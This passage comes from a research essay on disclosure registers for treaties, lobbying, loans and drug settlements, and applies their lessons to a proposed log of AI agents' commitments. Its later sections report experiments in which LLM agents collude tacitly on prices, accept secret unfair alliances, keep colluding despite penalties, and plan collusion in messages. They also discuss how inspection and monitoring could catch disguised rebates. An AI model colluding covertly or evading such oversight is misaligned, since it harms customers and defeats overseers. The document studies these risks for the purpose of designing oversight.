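| Freight rates | Prices of railroads and, later, truckers | Before charging them | Fines, prison; customer owes the filed price | ICC, then bankruptcy trustees | None | Standard Oil's rebates |
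| Secured loans | Most claims on business property other than land | None, but rank usually dates from filing | Loss of priority | Other creditors and trustees | None | Collateral pledged twice at First Brands |
| Securities filings | Important contracts; stakes above 5% | Four or five business days | Mostly fines | SEC | None | TCI's swaps on CSX shares |
| Drug settlements | Full terms, including spoken ones | Ten business days | Up to $18,768 a day | FTC and Justice Department | None | Spoken promise over Plavix |
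| Lobbying, US | Clients, issues and spending | Quarterly | Up to $200,000 or five years in prison | GAO and prosecutors | 48% of people paid to influence policy, 2012 | Staying under 20% of working time |
| Lobbying, EU | Lobbyists and their costs or funding | Before a meeting | No meeting | Officials and register staff | None | Alleged payments from Qatar |

The three percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Lillich's 44% is the share of settlements that the United Nations had both registered and published. The 71% measures punctuality only among items that the State Department reported, so an agreement it never reported doesn't lower the figure. The 48% comes from LaPira's sample, which included many people who had no duty to register.

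### Why deterrence is hard to measure

Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many commitments parties had a duty to file, but a register shows only how many they filed. Suppose parties have a duty to file 100 commitments one year and file 60, then have a duty to file 200 the next year and file 100. Filings have risen by two thirds, but the compliance rate has fallen from 60% to 50% and the number of hidden commitments has risen from 40 to 100.

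Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a deal abandoned for fear of exposure leaves no record. A fall in filings could mean parties are making fewer objectionable deals or hiding more of them.

Economists who study price-fixing cartels have the same difficulty. Bos, Davies and Ormosi, in *The deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, point out that very little is known about deterred cartels, and that detected cartels may not resemble them. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, therefore used legal cartels to estimate what firms would do without enforcement. Their best estimate is that enforcement deters two thirds of the potential harm, or at least half on cautious assumptions.

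We seldom have a baseline for how common hidden commitments were without a register. The closest is the period before 1870 in Kuo's history of alliances, when secret pacts were as rare as they were in the League of Nations' time.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers can find commitments that nobody filed, and see where they cluster, by comparing a register with a list that somebody else compiled, as Lillich, LaPira, and Hathaway and colleagues did. Hathaway and colleagues found no report to Congress for 45% of the finance, trade and investment agreements they examined, compared with 17% of the defence agreements. This is partly because lawyers at the US trade negotiator's office considered its own approval procedure an alternative to the State Department's. *Trade Transparency* reports that few publication or reporting rules might apply to trade deals, and that the agencies dispute even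 those. Some of the gap therefore reflects a disagreement about which agreements the rules cover, and the trade officials may not have been hiding anything.

An outside list contains only what its compiler could find, so it tends to miss the best-kept secrets and make compliance look too high. It can also make compliance look too low by including items that nobody had to file.

Audits that sample filings, such as GAO's, are good at finding late or inaccurate ones, but they miss whatever parties left off the register. Their results can even improve when inaccurate filers stop filing. If 90 of 100 reports are accurate and five of the ten inaccurate filers stop, accuracy rises to about 95%.

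The remaining evidence emerged later, from archives, lawsuits and bankruptcies. These sources provide the most detail, including what the parties said in private, but they over-represent deals that went wrong. The truckers' unfiled discounts came to light because the truckers went bankrupt, and those truckers may have discounted more recklessly than the survivors. Archives also open slowly, so recent years appear to have had fewer hidden commitments than they did.

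Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to reduce this bias. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny whether or not they had done anything wrong. Suppose fraud is equally common among Andersen's former clients and other companies, but investigators find it at 3% of the former clients and only 1% of the others. Ordinary scrutiny must then be missing at least two thirds of it. Dyck and colleagues estimated from the real data that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. A regulator could apply the same method to a register by thoroughly inspecting a random sample of the parties required to file.

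### Estimating what two lists miss

Researchers can estimate how many commitments are missing from both of two lists with the method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose an official register contains 400 agreements and a newspaper has found 300 through its own reporting, with 200 on both lists. The newspaper found half of the registered agreements. If it is equally good at finding unregistered ones, its 300 are half of all the agreements, so there are 600:

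total = 400 × 300 / 200 = 600

Together, the two lists contain 500 different agreements, which leaves 100 on neither. The register's compliance rate would be 400 out of 600, or 67%.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used this method to count infections, gives a formula for the margin of error. For these numbers it yields a range of roughly 565 to 635, but that range allows only for chance. The Dutch study also lists the conditions for a sound estimate:

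- The population must be clearly defined.
- Researchers must be able to match entries reliably.
- Neither list may depend on the other.
- Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

Hidden commitments are likely to fail to meet the last condition, because parties who keep a deal off the register will usually try to keep it out of the newspaper too.

The estimate is also too low if both lists draw on the same source. Suppose the newspaper found only 200 agreements through its own reporting, 100 of them on the register. The correct estimate is 400 × 200 / 100, or 800. But suppose a clerk at the register also gave the newspaper copies of 100 other registered agreements. The newspaper's list grows to 300 and the overlap to 200, so the formula gives 600. The estimated number of unregistered agreements falls by 200 and the apparent compliance rate rises from 50% to 67%,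 even though the copies contained no information about unregistered agreements.

Both lists can also miss the same agreements even if neither copies the other. If the register and the newspaper rely on written contracts, the estimate of 600 may be right for written agreements, but there could be another 600 spoken ones that neither would record. The estimate will instead be too high if the newspaper prefers to print agreements missing from the register, because the two lists will then have little overlap.

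Adding a third list doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) examined three lists of problem drug users in England, from treatment services, arrests and probation. The justice system refers some people to treatment, so many names appeared on more than one list for that reason alone. Four statistical models fitted the lists perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain that every such estimate depends on an assumption about the missing cases that can't be tested with the data. They advise against publishing any estimate if no assumption can be justified.

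Executive agreements illustrate the difficulty of applying the formula to real lists. The State Department produced 5,689 memos. The private database HeinOnline had the agreements for 4,718 of them, plus roughly 1,000 to 1,400 others that State probably should have reported. The formula gives an estimate of only 200 to 300 more missing from both lists, which would mean State reported about 80% of the total. But for years State sent HeinOnline copies of what it was sending Congress, and an agreement that State had overlooked would often be missing from both lists. The true rate could therefore be well below 80%, although some of the missing memos may have been lost, which would raise it.

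### Sanctions and the filer's own interest

Severe sanctions did little to deter hidden commitments when nobody applied them. The League's rule made unregistered treaties non-binding, yet France and Poland continued to treat their secret convention as binding. American lobbyists can face up to five years in prison under the lobbying law, but prosecutors reported no cases against lobbyists under that law in 2025.

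Sanctions could, however, influence people before anyone had suffered them, and their timing and target mattered more than their size. Drug companies, for example, seem to have begun cutting back on suspicious payments before the Supreme Court ruled that these could be illegal. By contrast, tens of thousands of lawsuits against truckers' customers did little to get discounts filed, because the bills came years late and went to the wrong party.

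Parties also file more reliably when they gain from it. Lenders file to protect their priority over other creditors, lobbyists in Brussels register to get meetings, and Qatar registered the minutes it had signed with Bahrain shortly before relying on them in court.

Drug companies are the main exception. They gained nothing by sending their settlements to the FTC, yet between 2004 and 2012 they filed 131 that included suspicious payments. But they had little to fear from the courts at the time, and a whole settlement would have been hard to conceal.

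Self-interest also gives people more reason to file an entry than to make it accurate. A lender's notice protects its rank among creditors even if the borrower has lied about the collateral, and a lobbyist who understates spending can still get a meeting.

### How hidden deals changed form

A party that wants to avoid disclosure can break the rule by hiding the deal or move the deal into a form the rule doesn't cover. In the filing condition (D < pF + E), the party compares D, its loss from disclosure, with pF + E, its expected loss from hiding. If moving the deal is also possible, at a loss of S, the party can choose the smallest loss among D, pF + E and S.

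In the rebate example, D was 2,000, and doubling the chance of detection raised pF + E to 2,500. The seller would then file or drop the deal if it had no other option. But if it can disguise the rebate as an advertising payment at a cost of 300, it will do that instead. Even a fine ten times larger wouldn't change this, because the seller no longer risks the fine. A regulator has to make the disguise more expensive, usually by widening coverage.

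In nearly every system, parties found easy ways to disguise their commitments. Governments called promises non-binding, and Gingrich's contracts stipulated that he was not lobbying. Bodnar made a spoken promise where a written one would have failed review. Patrick James allegedly borrowed through companies whose names would not appear in a search for First Brands. TCI used swaps, which gave it the profits of share ownership without the votes. Disguising a commitment was easiest when the parties did not need what they had to give up. Allies who never planned to sue each other, for example, lost little by calling their agreement non-binding.

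The same thing happens with rules unrelated to secret deals. American employers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they can avoid doing so by spreading the dismissals over time so that fewer than 50 workers are involved, according to *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007).

The growth of non-binding agreements looks like displacement on a much larger scale. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that non-binding agreements have become more common in the United States and include many of its most consequential recent agreements. An earlier sample in which only 9% of agreements were non-binding is weak evidence against this, because it came from a treaty library, which is likely to hold few non-binding texts. But avoiding reports to Congress is only one possible motive for choosing a non-binding agreement.

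Congress widened the disclosure duty in 2022. In *Transparency of International Agreements Under the Revised Case-Zablocki Act*, Bradley (2024) saw substantial improvement after six months but recommended further changes. The exemption for defence and intelligence remains large. The Cato Institute (2026) cites an estimate by Bradley and two colleagues that the Defense Department alone had identified more than 6,000 non-binding instruments.

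Broad definitions don't always prevent evasion, though. The League's rule covered "every treaty or international engagement", but governments still kept military annexes secret. The drug law covered spoken promises, but Bodnar made one anyway. In his case, the broad coverage made the omission illegal, which gave prosecutors something to charge once Apotex had reported the promise.

### Who uses the information

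General research on disclosure helps explain when filings change behaviour. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil compare eighteen major disclosure policies and conclude that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. For eight of the eighteen, Fung and colleagues reviewed existing studies and rated the results.

| Rating | Policies |
|---|---|
| Highly effective | Company accounts, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, mortgage lending data |
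| Moderately effective | Nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports, workplace chemical hazards |
| Ineffective | Hospital safety reports, notice of plant closures and mass layoffs |

Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure works when people receive the information as they make a decision and the organisation notices how they respond. A diner in Los Angeles sees the hygiene grade at the restaurant's door. Restaurants with high grades earned more, those with a C earned less, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. By contrast, workers receive notice of a layoff after the employer has decided. The theory fits the ratings well, but Fung and colleagues produced both, so the fit is not an independent test.

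The best-known sceptics of mandated disclosure are the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that requiring experts to inform inexperienced people about unfamiliar choices, such as a mortgage or an operation, regularly fails and can crowd out better regulation. People dislike such decisions and struggle to understand the forms. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) adds that every new disclosure competes with all the others for attention. Even an excellent mortgage form is one of at least 50 that the borrower receives when signing for the loan.

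Critics accept some of this but reject the conclusion. Bubb, in *TMI?*, agrees that disclosure duties often rest on wrong assumptions about how people think, but wants researchers to test which duties work instead of presuming that they all fail. One reviewer in The Regulatory Review says that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to succeed. Another reviewer there considers weak disclosure a symptom of governments' failure to regulate the market. *Disclosure as Distribution* questions whether "failure" is the right word for what Ben-Shahar and Schneider documented.

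Bubb's position fits the registers best. Most people who read the registers are lenders, investors, regulators and lawyers, who are used to the choices they face, so the sceptics' main argument applies only in part. But experts can also have too many other demands on their attention, as did the lawyers on the congressional committees that received executive agreements.

The mortgage data is evidence against another of Ben-Shahar's claims, that the advisers and other intermediaries who digest information for the public don't need mandated disclosure. Few borrowers looked at the data, but community groups used it to show that banks discriminated and to negotiate with them, and regulators consulted it before approving bank mergers. The FTC likewise used the settlements it received to identify suspicious payments on behalf of patients and insurers, who could not see the settlements.

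Some filings have an effect even if nobody reads them. A lender that files a notice protects its priority whether or not a later lender searches the register. The filer can also learn something by preparing the filing. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports, some said they paid attention to the total for the first time.

Close reading of the filings doesn't always help the public either. When the Danish government published concrete prices, the information was most useful to concrete makers, and buyers ended up paying more.

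## What carries over to a log of AI agents' commitments

A log of AI agents' commitments would probably work best where a third party, such as a payment service, has to act before a deal can go through. It would do little about understandings that two agents can carry out by themselves. Software could prevent much of the neglect that left treaties unregistered, since an agent can file an entry in a fraction of a second. But in recent experiments, agents often colluded without making an explicit promise, so there would have been nothing to log.

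### Proposals so far

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes shared systems that would help agents deal safely with each other. One is the commitment device, a mechanism that makes a party keep its promise. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the money until both sides perform. A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, pays out automatically when its conditions hold. The other side can read the program before relying on it, just as Schelling's seller needed to see the buyer's bet. But without a reliable source of data, the program can't check physical conditions, such as the state of a building. A principal can also defeat some devices by switching the agent off.

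Chan and colleagues warn that agents that are better at cooperating may do so at other people's expense. The secret rebate is an example. A device that guaranteed C its 2,000 would make the deal safer for C but wouldn't help B, so promises still need to be disclosed even when a tool can enforce them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats collusion as one of the main ways groups of agents can go wrong, alongside conflict and failures to coordinate. It identifies an underlying cause, that some parties know more than others, and *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) suggests public logging as a remedy.

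Most proposals since then would register the agents rather than their promises. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a plan from a workshop held that August, under which a third-party registry would give each agent an identifier tied to a legally responsible person. Anyone dealing with the agent could check that the identifier exists, or ask for more information if the stakes were high. A neutral party would hold sensitive data and release it only through legal process. In *A critical and timely question*, Dyson supports a registry of internet addresses ending in .agent, whose owners would accept duties of transparency and liability.

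*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports Werbach's proposal that full registration also require a bond, money the owner stands to lose. The paper points out that the EU's register of high-risk AI systems doesn't control what a system does once it is running.

Like the lobbying registers, these would show who acts for whom but not what anyone promised. They would still be useful to a log of commitments, because penalizing an omission requires knowing who is responsible for it.

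*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) comes closer to recording promises. Each agent would sign a statement of the limits on its behaviour before joining a task, then log what it does. Digests of both records would go on a shared ledger. But the agent's side writes both records, and as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes about similar registries, a claim stored permanently on a blockchain can still be inaccurate.

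*Treaty-Following AI* is the closest proposal to treaty law. It proposes that states build agents to refuse instructions that would breach a chosen treaty, but it doesn't propose a register of the agents' promises. No published proposal seems to argue from treaty registration, so the lessons below are inferences from the older registers.

### A hotel booking that both sides record

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026), written by two IBM employees, describes the closest design to a log of commitments. In its hypothetical example, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption. A hotel's agent offers 120 rooms at 640 dirhams each, the airline's agent proposes 560, and the hotel's agent counters with 600. Each proposal is a separate signed record.

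Before the airline's agent can accept, the airline's control software checks the agent's authority and reserves the full 72,000 dirhams. The acceptance identifies the exact version of the offer by its digest, so nobody can later claim that it referred to the price of 640. The hotel then allocates the rooms and signs a confirmation that identifies that acceptance. If the confirmation doesn't arrive by the deadline, the airline keeps the money reserved, because the hotel may already have committed.

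Eberhardt and Habiba have built the messaging part of this system but have only specified the commercial part. They don't claim that a shared record works better than signed records that each pair of companies keeps separately. It may not work better for a dispute between the airline and one hotel. The argument for a register is that it would inform outsiders such as B, who would never see a record that the seller and C kept between themselves.

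### What to log, and when

A log's rules should define a commitment by its effect, not its form. Governments avoided filing promises by calling them non-binding, and an agent could make a promise through a contract, a line in a chat or a setting in its pricing software. A workable test is whether an arrangement limits what a party will do later and would change the decision of someone relying on what that party has said. The rebate meets this test because B would not have ordered at 10 if it had known about it.

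Such a broad definition needs a threshold, to avoid the League's mistake of applying the same rule to secret alliances and postal agreements. Eberhardt and Habiba's software calculates the most that each deal could cost and blocks the agent from accepting a deal if it can't find a limit. A log could require an entry when that maximum exceeds a certain amount, adding up all deals between the same parties so that they can't avoid the requirement by splitting a large promise into small ones. Promises with no price, such as a promise not to sell in a region, would need a separate rule.

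Agents should log a commitment when they make it, before either side performs. Treaty registers let governments wait until a dispute arises to register a treaty. A log should instead follow secured lending and count a late entry only from the day it is filed. It should date entries by its own clock, not the parties'. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends a period in which a party can cancel a high-value commitment. A party could use that time to withdraw if a conflicting entry appeared.

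Both sides should have to log a commitment. Apotex's filing exposed the promise that Bristol-Myers had left out of its own. With linked records like those for the hotel booking, software could compare the two sides' accounts immediately. It would find a mismatch if C's record mentioned a rebate and the seller's didn't, but it would miss a rebate that neither side recorded.

An entry that refers to an unlogged commitment should stay pending until the parties supply that commitment. The United Nations does this with its pending file, and in Eberhardt and Habiba's design missing evidence blocks the decision. Switzerland's backlog is a reason to start with new commitments only, so that thousands of old contracts don't delay current business. For a small deal, a visible note that something is missing would be enough. These measures don't detect a side agreement that no entry mentions.

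### Keeping terms confidential

If every price were public, sellers' agents could use the log to keep prices high, as Danish concrete makers did with published invoices. The parties could instead publish only a hash of their terms. If the entry is short, such as a price, a reader could hash every likely price and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the terms before hashing them prevents this.

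But a digest would not tell B what C pays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that agents prove particular facts without revealing the details. For example, a buyer could prove that it has enough money without showing its balance. The seller could likewise prove that none of its logged prices is below 10. In the rebate example, that proof would be correct but would still mislead B, because the log shows C paying 10.

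Eberhardt and Habiba found a related problem when they extended their example to three competing hotels. Each hotel is allowed to see only its own deal, so the shared record splits into three two-party records, and only the airline can read them all. This works if the airline is honest, but in the rebate example the party in the middle is the seller, who has the most to hide. Someone independent therefore needs to be able to read the entries. The FTC has this role for drug settlements. The neutral party in Hadfield and colleagues' plan could have it for agents, but it would release data only after harm had occurred, and an inspector looking for hidden rebates would need access earlier.

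### Paying someone to read the log

Congressional staff received thousands of executive agreements and had no time to read them. Agents would make this problem much worse. Suppose a company's agents log 10,000 commitments a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking one day's commitments would take about 833 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for more than 100 people.

An AI system could read every entry and flag those that conflict, but a false entry can look perfectly consistent. A human inspector could thoroughly examine a random 1% of entries, asking for bank records and the agents' messages. That is 100 entries a day, about one person's work. A single disguised rebate would have a 1% chance of being in the sample. If the seller disguised 200, the inspector would have an 87% chance of picking at least one. Random inspection is therefore much better at finding repeated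 deception than isolated cases.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose rewards for agents that report collusion and immunity for the first participant to confess. Both ideas come from competition law and would give C a reason to do what Apotex did. Idowu and colleagues also note that agents could abuse these incentives by falsely reporting competitors or by taking turns to collude and confess. A reward should therefore depend on evidence that others can check.

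The parties being inspected should not choose or pay the log's readers. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites TrustARC certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites. The log's operator could charge a small fee on every entry to fund readers, without letting any company pick its own.

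### Refusing to honour unlogged commitments

Courts could refuse to enforce a commitment that the parties hadn't logged. The rule should penalise only the party that failed to log, or it will repeat the injustice of the truckers' unfiled discounts, which customers lost because the carriers hadn't filed them. If a seller's agent promises a buyer a price and only the buyer's agent logs it, the buyer should still be able to enforce the promise. But this sanction hardly affects partners who never intend to sue, as France and Poland showed, and two agents that trade constantly could soon be in the same position.

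Payment services are in a stronger position because they could reject any transfer that doesn't cite a log entry before the money moves, as browsers can reject unlogged certificates. This works only while the parties need that service. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on agents' access to ordinary payments could push them towards cryptocurrencies, which have weaker identity checks and no easy way to reverse a transfer.

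Some deals need no payment. If two sellers' agents agree not to undercut each other, each keeps the agreement by not lowering its price. Courts and payment services can't block the deal by refusing to enforce or process it, and the only people who could object are customers who don't know about it.

The other party could also refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't log. This resembles the rule in Brussels and has the same weakness. B would refuse, but C would go ahead because it wants the rebate. An agent's reputation for logging might still influence which partners honest companies choose, but only if the agent can't shed a bad reputation. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost and present it as new. Penalties therefore have to reach the principal.

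A bond would do that. In the rebate example, the seller avoids a price cut of 2,000 by hiding the rebate. If the chance of detection is 10% and the parties don't need a court, the seller would have to risk losing more than 20,000 for hiding the rebate to be unprofitable, but its total profit on both orders is only 8,000. If inspection raised the chance to 50%, a bond of just over 4,000 would be enough. Paying for readers may therefore deter more than requiring larger bonds, which small companies would struggle to post.

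### How agents differ from states and companies

Automatic logging would remove the kind of paperwork that probably kept many harmless treaties off the United Nations register. D in the filing condition (D < pF + E) would fall to nearly zero for commitments that nobody wants to hide. The log would fill quickly, but mostly with harmless entries.

Agents also leave better evidence than people do. Nobody recorded what Bodnar said in Toronto, but a company can keep every message its agents exchange. An inspector could also restart a saved copy of an agent, offer it a secret rebate and see what it does. Fish and colleagues did something similar with pricing agents. They returned the agents to an earlier point in a simulation and gave them notes expressing concern about a price war, and the agents then charged more.

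But the principal usually controls that evidence and may want secrecy as much as TCI or Bristol-Myers did. Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge that their method can't stop a company that runs its own control software from signing false statements. A principal would find it harder to alter logging software that runs on a marketplace's or payment service's computers. Even then, two managers could settle the rebate by phone and tell their agents only to trade at 10. The log would be misleading because it would omit the rebate, even if the agents logged everything they knew.

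### Experiments on collusion between agents

Agents can also collude without anyone making a promise. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, and their instructions didn't mention collusion. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages, so a log of commitments would have been empty in every run. Garra ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76% of runs when the instructions warned against undermining profits, and in 29% when they pointed out that undercutting a rival can increase sales.

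Garra then tried three remedies. A written warning reduced the high prices but didn't eliminate them. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another seller that priced at random lowered them most.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement in a different market. They built on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), which found that agents choosing how much of several products to make divided the market between them without communicating directly. The new experiment used six pairings of models and ran 90 markets under each of three regimes.

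| Regime | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | No reliable improvement |
| Monitoring with warnings, fines and suspension | 5.6% |

The third regime kept an append-only log, but the experiment is better evidence for enforcement than for logging. The log recorded cases and penalties, not the firms' promises, and the evidence came from the firms' published quantities, prices and market shares. The experiment also didn't test a log without penalties. For deterrence, it requires the expected penalty to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. This is the filing condition without E, which suits agents that don't need a court.

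Penalties worked less well in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), where pairs of agents checked each other's work on code. Agents were allowed to approve work only after seeing their partner's complete record, but the record never fit into the messages they could send, and approving anyway usually earned more. Shi and colleagues, who designed the task, had seen collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, once both agents had broken the rule twice, and then resumed these histories under different conditions for a total of 1,325 runs.

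The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both agents' memories wiped as the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

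Only 9 of the 45 histories began with an explicit agreement, and none of those 9 involved GPT-6-Luna. In the other 36, the agents came to approve each other's work without one, so even a complete log of explicit agreements would not have recorded the start of those cases.

Excluding one offender didn't solve the problem either. When Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair and kept paying the reward, collusion returned within five rounds in half the GPT-6-Luna runs, all the DeepSeek runs and 13 of the 15 Gemini runs. A marketplace that bans one agent may also have to inspect that agent's partners. Wiping the agents' memories worked, but it would destroy evidence unless an inspector had copied the memories first.

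The most effective remedy that left the agents' memories intact was to make the rule possible to follow. Once complete records could get through, the agents approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. As Cahyono recognises, approving a summary was a fairly reasonable response to an impossible rule, so it was hardly collusion. The result still suggests that if a log's entry form can't hold the terms agents actually agree, they may learn to file something else and keep doing so after the form improves.

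In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models an alliance in a game, through either a private channel or a shared hint, and told them it was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the time. The two that always refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted when neutral wording replaced the references to unfairness. A log that relies on agents to recognise improper deals would therefore depend heavily on how the deals are described to them.

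The partner also had to agree, which blocked many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private channel, but only 30% of its offers led to an alliance because it often chose Claude as its partner, and Claude always declined. An agent that declines a secret deal could report it, and its report may be a more promising source of information than a confession by an agent that accepted.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote with what they did. The researchers gave two agents in a cooperative group a private channel, without telling them to collude, and tested nineteen models. With eleven models, the pair did better relative to the rest of the group than it had without the channel, but its messages looked clearly more collusive with only two. The count of eleven is weak evidence, since about half the models would show some gain by chance. When the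 researchers told the pair to put its own interests first, fifteen models showed a gain.

Nakamura and colleagues also saw agents write plans to collude and then often act normally. A reader who judged agents only by their messages would therefore raise some false alarms as well as miss some collusion.

### Two purchasing agents and a hidden rebate

Suppose B and C each use a purchasing agent to buy from the seller in the rebate example. All three companies have to log their commitments, and the payment service rejects any transfer that doesn't cite a log entry.

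At 9:00 the seller's agent and B's agent log an order for 1,000 units at 10, together with the promise that no competitor of B will pay less. At 9:05 C's agent refuses to pay 10. The seller's agent offers to invoice C at 10 and return 2,000 afterwards, and C's agent accepts. Both agents log C's order at 10.

If either agent also logs the rebate, software will find the conflict with the promise to B within seconds, and B can cancel its order or claim the lower price. A seller that expects this has no reason to offer a secret rebate. Using the earlier figures, it would earn 6,000 by selling to both buyers at 8 and 5,000 by selling only to B at 10, so it would probably offer both of them 8.

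If neither agent logs the rebate, the log shows two orders at the same price, and B sees nothing wrong. What happens next depends on how C gets its money.

| How C benefits | What the log shows | How the rebate could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer of 2,000 | C's order at 10 | The payment service rejects the transfer and reports it |
| A payment for advertising | The order and an advertising contract | A reader asks to see the advertisements |
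| A discount on another product next month | Two ordinary orders | An inspector reads the agents' messages |
| An unspoken habit of favouring C | Ordinary orders | Somebody compares what B and C pay over many months |

The payment service stops only the plain transfer. The advertising contract leaves a false entry in the log that a reader can question and a prosecutor can use. With the later discount, the log contains no evidence of the promise, although the agents' messages may. With the unspoken habit, there was never a promise, so even the messages may contain nothing incriminating.

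C could report the rebate, but it makes 1,500 on the order by reselling its units at 9.50, and it would lose most of that if B could also buy at 8 and compete on price. A reward of 3,000 from the seller's bond would be more than C makes on one such order. But if C expects the same rebate every month, the reward equals only two months of the profit C makes by staying silent.
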